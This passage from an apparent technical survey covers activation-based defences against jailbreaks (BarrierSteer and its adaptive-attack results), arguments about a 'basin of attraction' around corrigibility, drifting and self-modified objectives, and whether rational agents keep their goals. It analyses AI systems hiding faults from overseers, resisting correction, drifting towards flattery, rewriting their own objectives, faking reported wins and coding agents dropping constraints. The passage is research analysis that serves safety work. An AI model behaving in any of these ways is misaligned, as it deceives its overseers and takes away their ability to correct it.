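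They also replayed the troubling case studies with the cap in place. The capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested contacting other people. The replay used the original user messages, so it shows better replies to a fixed script, but not how the conversation would have gone.

### BarrierSteer

Capping uses one straight boundary and doesn't account for how the activations are moving. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which uses a curved boundary and a barrier condition that limits how fast a state may approach the edge of the safe region. Nobody can write down this region for a language model's activations, so BarrierSteer uses a trained classifier to find it.

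The training data are activations from layer 20 of a model, recorded at every token of safe and unsafe responses. Every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. The classifier, a small neural network, learns a score b that should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. This score serves as the barrier function.

BarrierSteer treats the change from one token's activations to the next, k = h(t) − h(t − 1), as a velocity that a controller can alter. If k violates the barrier condition, the method replaces it with

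u = k − (∇b·k + αb)∇b/|∇b|²,

where b and its gradient are taken at h(t), and α sets the strength of the correction. The new activations are h(t − 1) + u. This is the same formula as for a robot's safety filter.

Suppose the classifier is linear and the score falls from 0.3 at one token to −0.2 at the next. With α = 0.01, the correction cancels the fall and brings the score to 0.302. Even a small α therefore has a strong effect when the previous token was safe.

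To enforce several barriers at once, Tran and colleagues merge their scores into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …).

B is never higher than the lowest individual score, so if B is positive, every score is positive too. The constant κ sets how closely B follows the lowest score. The merged correction took 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needed it, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method, which searches for a correction step by step.

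The table gives results for four models with and without BarrierSteer. The known attacks are nine methods of writing prompts that get around a model's safety training. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that work while the defence is running.

| Model | Known attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2 → 73.7 |
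| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The results against known attacks are excellent, but the classifier was trained on the same nine attack methods. The test used new harmful requests, so it shows that the defence generalises to new subjects, but it didn't include new kinds of attack. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness, which is true of three models. But the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, lost about half of its maths score, and reducing α to a tenth didn't restore it.

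A larger α protects the model better but makes it much less useful. In Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

Other tests suggest that the curved boundaries and the adaptive correction both matter. With 14 merged barriers, each trained on a different category of harm, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 0.9% of test prompts, compared with 22.8% without a defence. When Tran and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries with straight ones, the rate was 2.9%. When they used the classifier in Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, known attacks still succeeded at least 12.5% of the time, so most of the benefit came from adapting the correction to the current activations.

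### What the BarrierSteer theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected velocity u satisfies the barrier condition for the merged score B. If the activations moved continuously at that velocity, any that started in the region where B is at least zero would stay there, and any that started outside would approach it exponentially. The theorem assumes that this simplified motion is a good approximation over a single token.

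In a real model, the activations jump from one token to the next. If the boundary is curved, the score after a jump can differ from the estimate based on its gradient, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may leave the activations outside the region. The model also computes the next token's activations from the new token and the text before it, so they don't continue from the corrected ones at a chosen velocity.

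The theorem also covers only the classifier's score at one layer. If the classifier gives a positive score to activations that lead to a harmful answer, the method does not change them. Even if the score is right at layer 20, the later layers and the random choice of each word can still produce harmful text. Tran and colleagues say that they offer no worst-case guarantee about the text.

On Gemma, none of the known attacks succeeded against BarrierSteer, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. BarrierSteer applied the same formula in both tests, and the theorem covers both equally.

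## Is there a basin of attraction around corrigibility or human values?

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for a system. Its main appeal is that a corrigible system would help people bring it back to the safe region, which is better than relying on a barrier to hold back a model that would otherwise leave. Some alignment researchers also say that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so a system that starts out only roughly corrigible will become more so over time. If so, developers don't need to get everything right on the first attempt.

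### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this claim in *Corrigibility* (2017). His argument is about an "act-based" agent, which chooses each action according to what its overseer would currently prefer and has no long-term goal of its own.

1. The overseer's current preferences include a preference for the agent to be corrigible. If the agent resists correction, it has misjudged what the overseer wants.
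2. These preferences are easy to predict. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of people to know that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off. More capable agents should find such predictions easier.
3. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, errors included. A corrigible agent would build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.
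4. Agents with different errors will therefore all move towards the same place, provided that the errors are small enough to leave them corrigible.

Christiano compares building a corrigible agent to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. He contrasts such an agent with one that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because it serves those values. If their values differed even slightly, that second agent and its overseer would become adversaries.

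The argument depends mostly on the third step. The second step shows less than it seems to, because an agent that can predict its overseer's objections can also use those predictions to hide things. Christiano calls the argument informal and says it mostly applies to situations like those in training. He also accepts that a corrigible disposition learned from data can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that this kind of corrigibility doesn't protect against such failures.

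### Where the push comes from

In this argument the state is the preferences of the latest AI system in a series, and it moves whenever someone builds the next one. Let x measure how far a system is from perfect corrigibility. A simple model of the series is

x(next) = (1 − k)x + e,

where k is the share of the fault that correction removes and e is a new random error. An agent that copies its own preferences has k = 0, so errors accumulate. If each new error has a typical size of 1, the total after 100 versions typically has a size of 10. With k = 0.2 it never grows beyond about 1.7, however long the series. Even weak correction makes a large difference, which is why the argument is attractive.

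For correction to happen, someone has to notice the fault, the AI system has to allow the change, and the change has to work. So k is roughly a product,

k = d · a · f,

where d is the share of the fault that people detect, a is the system's acceptance of correction and f is the share of the detected fault that the fix removes. If developers detect half of a fault and their fixes remove 40% of what they detect, k is 0.2 for a system that accepts every change and 0 for one that resists every change. But k is also 0 for a perfectly willing system whose faults nobody can detect. Corrigibility allows correction to happen, but most of the push comes from the people who find and fix the faults. The system can raise d by reporting its own faults, though only those it recognises.

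Acceptance may be the easiest of the three to engineer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to construct goals that lead a system to accept updates. Each action is scored by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates, which removes the reason to resist them. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goal in a prompt. The method raises acceptance, *a*, but developers would still have to notice that the goal needs an update.

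### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the basin a larger role in *0. CAST* (2024), where CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms argues that developers should train an AI system to be corrigible and give it no other top-level goal. Almost any other goal gives a system a reason to protect itself from change, so a system that is partly corrigible and partly ethical might deceive its developers to preserve its own idea of ethics. Unlike Christiano, Harms therefore doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge reliably from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

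In this version, the push toward corrigibility explicitly comes from people. Almost-corrigible systems don't resist changes, and they gradually become fully corrigible "by being modified by their creators".

Whether developers can correct a nearly corrigible system until it is fully corrigible depends on how it falls short. If a system accepts corrections only on weekdays, its developers can fix it by telling it on a Monday to accept them every day. If it instead accepts every correction except one that would make it less protective of hospital patients, it may behave perfectly for years, but it will resist the correction that would remove the exception. This second system is outside the basin, even though its behaviour might seem closer to perfect corrigibility than the first system's.

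Harms also describes a force in the opposite direction. Training teaches a system to be effective, and effective systems generally protect themselves from interference, so corrigibility may weaken as ability grows. If this adds a share m to the fault in each round, the model becomes

x(next) = (1 − k + m)x + e.

When developers detect half of each fault, k = 0.2 and m = 0.1, so faults shrink. If developers come to detect only 20%, k falls to 0.08 and faults grow. The same point is then a hilltop instead of the floor of a basin, although the system is as willing to be corrected as before. Harms said in 2024 that it was unclear which force would be stronger.

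### What Harms retracted

Harms later added notes to the proposal saying that its mathematical measure of corrigibility had failed catastrophically and that the basin metaphor was flawed. The measure was meant to capture a person's power over the outcome. It scored outcomes by some set of values, then took the average score when the person's action expressed those values and subtracted the average score when the action expressed the person's real values. An AI system that maximised the difference was supposed to make outcomes depend on what people chose.

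Subtracting the second average is an error because it can give a harmful system a higher score than an obedient one. For example, a person might want either tea or coffee, with equal probability. By either set of values, the preferred drink is worth 1, the other drink 0 and a smashed cup −10. A system that always serves what the person asks for scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another system serves the requested drink only when the person really wants the other one, and otherwise smashes the cup. Its first average is −4.5 and its second is −10, so it scores 5.5. People usually ask for what they want, so this higher-scoring system would nearly always smash the cup. Without the subtraction, the obedient system scores 1 and the other −4.5. But even this corrected measure can reward a system for gathering power while it waits for an ambiguous request to become clear. Harms recommends keeping the original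 formula only as a cautionary tale.

Harms's second retraction concerns using a system's corrigibility to measure how near it is to a fully corrigible one. Training changes a system's weights, and a small change in weights can greatly change corrigibility. Similarly, the safety basins of language models are wide in random directions but very narrow in the worst ones. The nearest fully corrigible system might also need a different architecture, in which case no series of small changes to the weights would reach it.

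Harms still prefers corrigibility to other targets, but now expects developers to run out of visible faults long before a system is robustly corrigible. A reviewer of the proposal thought the basin metaphor exaggerated a real advantage, and considered the shortage of visible faults a problem with current training methods rather than with corrigibility as a target.

### A basin around human values

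A perfectly corrigible system follows its overseer, who may be wrong. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose values may be distorted. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or choose advisers who agree. The pair would end up with good values only if there were a basin around the overseer's true values as well as around corrigibility. This argument assumes that people can be mistaken about their own values, which some philosophers deny.

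Two equations make the point precisely. Let p be the values the AI system acts on, h the values the overseer currently holds and h\* the values the overseer would hold without any mistakes:

dp/dt = k(h − p),

dh/dt = m(p − h) + g(h\* − h).

Here k is how quickly the AI system adopts the overseer's values, m is how strongly it influences the overseer in return, and g is how strongly people correct their own moral mistakes. If g is zero, p and h converge to a weighted average of their starting values. When k is four times m, that average is 80% of the way from the system's starting values to the overseer's. The two then agree perfectly, but h\* has no effect on where they settle. If g is above zero, both converge to h\*, so Dai's question is whether g is positive and stays positive in a world with powerful AI.

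Awkwardly for Christiano, Dai also concludes that developers might not need corrigibility as much if there is a broad basin around human values. They could give a system roughly correct values and rely on the basin to remove the errors.

One commenter guessed that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others, and that people would stay inside it if they were careful enough. Dai replied that, by a generous estimate, only about three people were working full time on the relevant philosophical questions. Another commenter defended Christiano, arguing that corrigibility mainly prevents early mistakes from becoming permanent. Dai thought an overseer with bad reasoning habits could make mistakes permanent anyway, whereas developers might be able to inspect the habits a value-learning system had acquired. A third commenter suggested that there could be several stable outcomes, each reachable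 by steps that people at the time would approve of. The equations with g = 0 are an extreme case, because every state with p = h is an equilibrium.

### A system that corrects itself

Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024) relies more on the AI system itself to bring about alignment. It lists three requirements: the system must be willing to change the process by which it chooses actions, it must want the changes to serve what people want, and the changes must on balance improve the system without ever taking it out of the basin. To meet the last requirement, the system would have to succeed at a large research project on both human values and AI engineering.

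The first requirement has a logical problem. A system that uses its present goals to judge a proposed change to them will always reject it, because the new goals would sometimes lead to choices that rank lower by the present ones. If it judged by the new goals, it would just as predictably approve the change. Dearnaley argues that a capable system would see that neither answer is informative, and would then treat the question as scientific and look for evidence about which goals better match what its creators intended.

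His post sets out 23 steps by which a system might reach this conclusion. Several depend on the idea that anything people build, even something intelligent, has the purpose its builders intended. A system could accept all this and still not care what its builders intended. Dearnaley acknowledges the problem, and places the edge of the basin where a system's self-interest exactly balances its concern for its creators. Only a system whose concern for them is stronger would give up its self-interest as a design fault. He warns that language models may start outside the basin because they learn from text written by self-interested people. After informally questioning GPT-4, he judged it close to the basin but perhaps not quite inside. However, a model's ability to give an argument for changing its goals is only weak evidence that it would be willing to change them.

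Dearnaley shows that a basin of attraction doesn't require a single best set of values, which may not exist. Suppose two slightly different sets of values would be equally faithful to what people want. A system far from both can move closer to both at once. Once it is on the line between them, moving towards one takes it further from the other, so someone has to choose between them.

### A million directions

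Another objection to these basins comes from counting dimensions. A system with a million parameters can drift in a million directions, and a basin seems to exist only if the system would return after drifting in any of them. If the probability that it would return were 99.999% for each direction, independently of the others, the chance that it would return from all of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

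However, the claims need not be independent. A marble at the bottom of a round bowl returns from every side for the same reason. Similarly, a Lyapunov function can establish stability for any number of variables, since one inequality covers every direction. The counting argument would also imply that a dangerous system can't stay dangerous, which is implausible. And it applies better to random drift than to deliberate changes. Programmers regularly improve computer programs, even though most random edits would break them.

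Defenders of the basin claim lack the inequality needed to prove it. Training with small enough steps reduces the loss regardless of the number of parameters, but nobody has a loss that measures corrigibility. A corrigible system and a deceptive one can take the same actions in training and receive the same loss.

Testing the directions one at a time wouldn't be enough either. Take two variables that damp themselves and push each other:

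dx/dt = −x + 2y,  dy/dt = −y + 2x.

Each variable returns to zero if the other is held at zero. But if both start at the same value, they grow together without limit. Two faults in an AI system could interact this way if poor self-monitoring made the system less interested in being corrected, and that lack of interest made its self-monitoring worse.

The ecologist Robert May worked out in the 1970s when such interactions destabilise a large system. As Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, recounts, May was building on computer simulations by Gardner and Ashby, the same Ashby who built the homeostat. Suppose each of n variables damps itself at rate 1 and pushes every other variable with a random strength that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. For large n, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, the eigenvalues that determine stability fill a disc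 of radius σ√n around −1. The system is stable only if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which requires

σ√n < 1.

With σ = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.5 for 100 variables and about 1.6 for 1,000, so the smaller system is stable and the larger one is not. A system with 7 billion variables would be stable only if σ were below about 0.000012.

This calculation assumes that the pushes have no structure. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) lists the corresponding conditions for other patterns, which give very different limits for the same σ of 0.05.

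| How the variables push each other | Largest stable system |
|---|---|
| Every push is positive, so all variables reinforce one another | About 25 variables |
| Random, with each pair pushing each other equally, as in a gradient flow | About 100 |
| Random and independent | About 400 |
| One variable in each pair raises the other, which lowers it in return, with independent strengths | About 3,000 |
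| The same, with equal strengths in each pair | No limit |

Sparse connections also help, because if each variable interacts with only about 100 others, the left-hand side stays at 0.5 however large the system grows. Real ecosystems appear to have protective structure of this kind. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* examined 116 food webs from around the world and found no link between complexity and stability. The effects of predators on prey and of prey on predators were correlated, and many interactions were weak.

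The effect of the number of dimensions on corrigibility therefore can't be judged without knowing how the faults interact. Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would be disastrous, but replies that the likely errors occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, and that developers should design systems so that their likely successors stay in ravine-shaped regions of that space. If drift were confined to 100 directions, the relevant n would be 100 rather than a million, but nobody has shown that it is. Even a system that meets May's condition may recover only from very small disturbances, because the condition describes behaviour near an equilibrium and doesn't show how broad the basin is.

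### A ship tested on a lake

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the push towards corrigibility will stop too early. He compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can soon fix leaks, drag and poor balance, but lake tests can't show whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which is what the customer needs. Most of the work is estimating how the ocean differs from the lake, including wave force, rust and crew mistakes.

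Gillen gives examples of faults that might appear only after an AI system has helped to run many research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. The system might have a desire that it never considers because it can't yet realistically satisfy it. Or it might follow habits that please its developers until it examines those habits and finds that it doesn't endorse them. A willing system would report such faults if it knew of them, but until they appear it can only speculate about its future self, as its developers do.

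Developers of machine learning systems often deal with bad behaviour by training on examples of it until it disappears, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test. Let v be the visible part of a fault and w the hidden part. Suppose each round of correction halves v, but 30% of what disappears from view has merely become hidden. Starting from v = 1 and w = 0, ten rounds reduce v to about 0.001 and raise w to about 0.3. Correction then almost stops, because almost nothing visible is left to correct. Gillen describes this as the process running out of fuel. The attractor in this model is a line of states where v is zero and w can have any value, and the tests give the same result for all of them.

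BarrierSteer's weakness against adaptive attacks is a mild version of the same pattern. Gillen calls attacks on chatbots a partial analogy, because an adversary searches for weaknesses and developers can keep fixing the ones it finds.

Gillen considers several ways to keep correcting the system. Better tools for inspecting its internals would reveal more faults, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly. Developers could introduce the new conditions slowly and keep testing, but a system capable of advanced research may recognise the tests and pass them. They could also read its written reasoning, but a desire it has not yet considered won't appear there. He concludes that this route to a corrigible system is almost certain to fail unless developers pause and find designs they understand much better. The mechanism he describes is convincing, but "almost certain" depends on his rough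 estimate of how many serious faults could pass every test. He concedes that looking for such faults could lead him to overestimate the risk, though he also sees a bias towards underestimating it.

### Replies to Gillen

Seth Herd, who had earlier defended a basin of this kind, largely agreed in the comments. He now thinks little would keep a system in the basin once it realised its goals differed from its developers'. He still expects useful help from systems that haven't realised this, and thinks modest improvements to current methods might be enough.

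Another commenter asked why a system couldn't go through a middle stage in which it starts to notice a fault but still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but expected many of these changes to be quick, because a system that turns its attention to a habit may decide at once whether to keep it. The commenter replied that people often lose a religious faith in stages, over years. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time. So his objection doesn't rule out a basin during the change of conditions. The amount of correction during the middle stage depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone is watching, and neither side had measurements.

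Dearnaley disputed the claim that correction runs out, arguing that a more capable system can do more of the research into its own faults. He also argued that a system that learns about human values from evidence always remains correctable, because strong enough evidence will overturn any belief. Gillen replied that such a system stops deferring to people once it has learned what it thinks they want.

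Part of Dearnaley's case rests on a mistake about probability. He says that even a very confident learner has a 50% chance that its next update will lower its confidence, but only the average change has to be zero. If a learner is 99% sure of something and a test will settle the matter, its confidence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. The learner can still be corrected, but it expects nearly every objection to be mistaken, so it has little reason to seek objections out.

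His answer to the ship example is stronger. To find out how ten years of rust weakens a ship's bolts without waiting that long, engineers damage the paint, keep the joints in warm seawater until they have corroded by ten years' worth, and compare their strength with the calculated force of a freak wave. Safety engineering has many such tests, and Dearnaley expects AI safety to develop its own. But the seawater test works because engineers already know which conditions matter (salt, warmth and waves) and how much faster warm water corrodes steel. For an AI system that redesigns itself, researchers would first have to find out which conditions make it less safe.

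## When the objective itself changes

A system that redesigns itself may also change its own objective. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the potential function stays fixed while the system moves downhill. If the function changes, those changes can raise the potential by as much as each downhill step lowers it.

### A potential that moves

Suppose the potential V depends on the state x and on a number w that describes the objective. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

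dV/dt = −|∇V|² + (∂V/∂w)(dw/dt).

The first term is the usual descent. The second is the change in V that would occur even if the system stood still, and it can be positive and larger in magnitude than the first.

Take V = k(θ − w)²/2, so that the learner moves at dθ/dt = −k(θ − w), and let w move at a steady speed v. The learner falls behind until the gap is v/k, where the two terms cancel. *Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (2023) proves a general inequality of this kind,

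dV/dt ≤ −cV + ℓ|dw/dt|,

where V now measures how far the system is from its current equilibrium. The constant c is the rate at which the system would approach a fixed equilibrium, and ℓ measures how strongly w affects the motion. If the objective's speed never exceeds v, then V eventually falls to about ℓv/c, but not necessarily to zero.

If v is known, the learner can remove the lag by adding v to its motion. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization* (2024), exact tracking is possible only if the algorithm contains a model of how the objective moves. Noise makes tracking harder. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) splits the error into what remains of the initial error, the effect of noisy gradients and the effect of drift. Suppose w moves by 0.01 per step, the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k = 1. With a step size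 of 0.01, the learner lags by 1. With a step size of 0.5, it lags by only 0.02, but the noise scatters it by about 0.58. A step size of 0.07 gives a lag of 0.14 and a scatter of 0.19.

These results bound the distance between the learner and its objective, but they don't guarantee that the learner stays in a fixed safe region, because the set where V is small moves with w. They also assume that the objective moves independently of the learner. *A Framework for Time-Varying Optimization via Derivative Estimation* (2024) estimates the objective's motion when it isn't known in advance, but leaves to future work the case where the objective depends on the learner's state.

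### An objective that follows the system

Let θ be how much a chatbot flatters its users, and w the amount of flattery its training signal rewards. Users get used to the chatbot they have, so w moves towards θ at a rate β. They also always like slightly more flattery than before, which adds a constant push b:

dθ/dt = −k(θ − w),

dw/dt = β(θ − w) + b.

The mismatch between w and θ settles at b/(k + β), and both then move at speed kb/(k + β). With k = 4, β = 1 and b = 0.1, the mismatch stays at 0.02 while the objective moves by 0.08 per unit of time indefinitely. If both start at 0 and flattery above 1 is harmful, the chatbot becomes harmful after about 12.7 units of time. An audit that compared the chatbot with its current objective would find the same small mismatch before and after that point.

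Better learning makes the drift worse. Raising k to 99 cuts the mismatch to 0.001 but increases the drift's speed to 0.099, so the chatbot would seem better aligned with its objective while moving away from its original behaviour faster.

Without the push b, these equations are the previous section's model of an overseer and an AI system, with nobody correcting the overseer's mistakes. Every state with θ = w is then an equilibrium, so even random pushes that average zero make the objective wander along that line. To stop the drift, something has to pull w towards a fixed reference w\*. A pull of strength g adds −g(w − w\*) to dw/dt, and the objective then settles at a distance b/g from w\*. With b = 0.1 and g = 0.1 that distance is 1, so a weak pull limits the drift but leaves a large error. Some designers of self-modifying systems propose supplying this pull with a metagoal, a fixed goal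 about how other goals may change.

How a language model responds to pressure seems to depend on what it already favours. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models that write software on their own, using instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily abandoned constraints that opposed these values, but mostly resisted pressure to give up the values themselves. However, one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted from privacy towards usefulness. Violations tended to increase as the agents accumulated context, particularly under pressure, so a compliance check at the start of a task can miss later violations. The experiments measured behaviour, so it is harder to know whether anything like an objective changed inside the models.

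### Switching between learning rules

A self-modifying system can also change its learning rule. Even if every rule it uses would settle by itself, switching between them can make the system unstable. Take two numbers x and y, and two rules:

Rule A: dx/dt = −x + 6y,  dy/dt = −2y.

Rule B: dx/dt = −2x,  dy/dt = 6x − y.

Under either rule alone, both numbers go to zero from any starting point. Each rule is also a gradient flow in its own metric, meaning its own way of measuring distance. Under rule A, y shrinks at rate 2 and the combination x + 6y shrinks at rate 1. That is steepest descent on

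V = (x + 6y)²/2 + y²,

if distances are measured in the coordinates x + 6y and y. For rule B, the same holds with x and y exchanged.

At x = y = 1, rule A raises x at a speed of 5 and lowers y at a speed of 2, while rule B raises y at a speed of 5 and lowers x at a speed of 2. If the system alternates quickly between them, it follows the average of the two rules, so both numbers rise at an average speed of 1.5. The state then grows as exp(1.5t), though slower alternation is less dangerous.

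| Time under each rule before switching | Average growth rate |
|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 1.57 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.42 |

Ordinary gradient flows can't diverge this way if their potentials are convex and share a minimum x\*. The slope of a convex potential never leads downhill away from its minimum, so

d|x − x\*|²/dt = −2(x − x\*)·∇V ≤ 0

for each potential, and no order of switching can increase the distance to x\*. If the potential stays the same and only the metric changes, V keeps falling instead. So for convex potentials with a shared minimum, the growth requires a change in both the potential and the metric.

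Common training methods can change the loss and the metric at once. AdamW's rescaling depends on the size of recent gradients, so new training data change both. The proof for ordinary gradient flows doesn't cover this case, though such training won't necessarily diverge.

### What restores a guarantee

The strongest remedy is a single function that decreases under every rule the system may adopt, as |x − x\*|² does for ordinary gradient flows whose strictly convex potentials share a minimum at x\*. The timing of the changes then doesn't matter. Such a function can be hard to find. For a class of two-variable linear systems, *Stability of Planar Switched Systems* explains that stability under every switching pattern guarantees a common polynomial Lyapunov function, but no single degree is high enough for every system in the class. Failing to find one among all polynomials up to degree 10 therefore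 doesn't prove that none exists.

A system can also be stable if it waits long enough between changes. Give each rule its own Lyapunov function. Suppose the function in use falls at a rate of at least λ, and that replacing it with the next rule's function multiplies V by at most μ. After a wait of T and one change, V has been multiplied by at most μe^(−λT), which is below 1 if

T > ln μ / λ.

For rules A and B, with the potentials above, λ is 2 and μ is about 686, so any wait longer than 3.27 is enough. Changing the y² in rule A's potential to 17.5y², with the matching change for rule B, reduces μ to about 142 and the bound on the wait to 2.48. The true limit is 1.57, so even the improved bound is higher than necessary.

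*Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives a version of this theorem that requires only a minimum average wait between changes, so a few can occur in quick succession. The system still converges, but it may go far off course first. With μ = 142, the theorem allows three rapid changes to multiply V by nearly 3 million. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a minimum wait guarantees stability if every gap meets it, but not if only the average gap does.

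Restricting where changes may happen can also keep a system stable. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) examines two linear systems that are each stable but become unstable when switching between them is unrestricted. Using trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions, the paper shows that the switched system is stable when it may switch only inside two small boxes in the state space, one for each direction of change.

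*Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a pair of linear systems that settles under every periodic schedule of switching between them but isn't stable under arbitrary switching. A developer could therefore test every repeating pattern of updates and still miss a non-repeating one that makes the system unstable.

If the rules have different equilibria, as rules for different objectives usually do, the system can't converge while it keeps switching, but it may stay bounded. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) gives an example with three equilibria, each at distance 1 from the origin, and uses a fourth-degree Lyapunov function to show that trajectories stay bounded however fast the system switches. The function x² + y² also works for this example and shows that every trajectory ends up within about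 1.42 of the origin.

All these remedies require a list of the permitted changes, or at least a bound on their effects. No such list is obvious for a system that can rewrite any part of itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides what such a system might change into five parts: the models it can represent, its learning algorithm, its rule for accepting edits, its memory and its reward. A change that improves performance now can make later correction less effective. For example, if developers correct 100 mistakes, a system limited to simple models may have to change its general behaviour to fit the corrections, but one that has expanded its capacity enough can memorise them and change nothing else. The paper therefore argues that general guarantees about learning hold only if there is a limit on the capacity the system can reach by editing itself.

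### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

Drift would be less of a concern if a system were sure to preserve its own objective. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that advanced systems will do this. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies, or "drives", that he expects in advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracts them. One is to protect the utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the system wants them. In an example from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an agent that loves books would reject a change that made it want to burn them, because its future self would then destroy what it now values.

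*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving systems. Even if this is right, the attraction is towards rationality, not any particular goal. If an accident turns the book lover into a rational book burner, the same argument implies that it will protect its new goal. Each goal would then be an equilibrium but not an attractor, like the states with θ = w in the chatbot example.

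Omohundro also lists exceptions. An agent might delete parts of a large utility function if it never expects to use them, adopt and reveal a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or accept a partial change to avoid destruction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine that wants only paperclips. A more powerful AI system captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine would serve its present goal better by giving that goal up. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a decision-theoretic analysis by Gallow found that randomly chosen desires produce a bias towards preserving desires but don't guarantee that they will be preserved.

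Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when the argument holds. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next objective or policy. They compare three kinds of agents that differ in how they evaluate the future.

One example is a chess agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that is always fully satisfied. Suppose the agent would win half its games without the change, but would lose every game after it because winning would no longer affect how well its objective is met. A win is worth 1, and each later game counts 10% less than the one before, so winning every future game would be worth 10.

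| Agent | Objective it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of keeping its objective | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its objective, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its objective and changing it, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original objective in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding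 up its own code.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, that it knows what each modification will do and that nobody else can modify it. The theorem also doesn't rule out another way of cheating, in which the agent tampers with the chess program so that it reports wins. It doesn't apply to the flattering chatbot, because user feedback changes the chatbot's objective without anyone comparing the new objective with the old one and choosing between them.

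Some philosophers deny that rationality requires even a realistic agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues in its abstract that when an agent abandons a goal, it never fails to pursue a goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still has the goal but neglects a necessary means to it.

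The critic seems right about any agent that judges the whole future by its present goal, because such an agent counts an unpainted wall as a failure at any time. But whether an AI system judges the future this way depends on how it was built, not just on whether it is rational. In the discussion, a defender of the paper accepted that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons.

An experiment with coding agents shows that writing a goal down may do little to keep it from changing. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve its own programs over 15 sessions, with a short statement of values in its instructions. One version of the statement favoured openness to change and another favoured caution. In the main experiment, the researchers restored the original statement before every session. On a programming-contest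 problem, agents told to be open used different search methods from cautious ones and scored higher.

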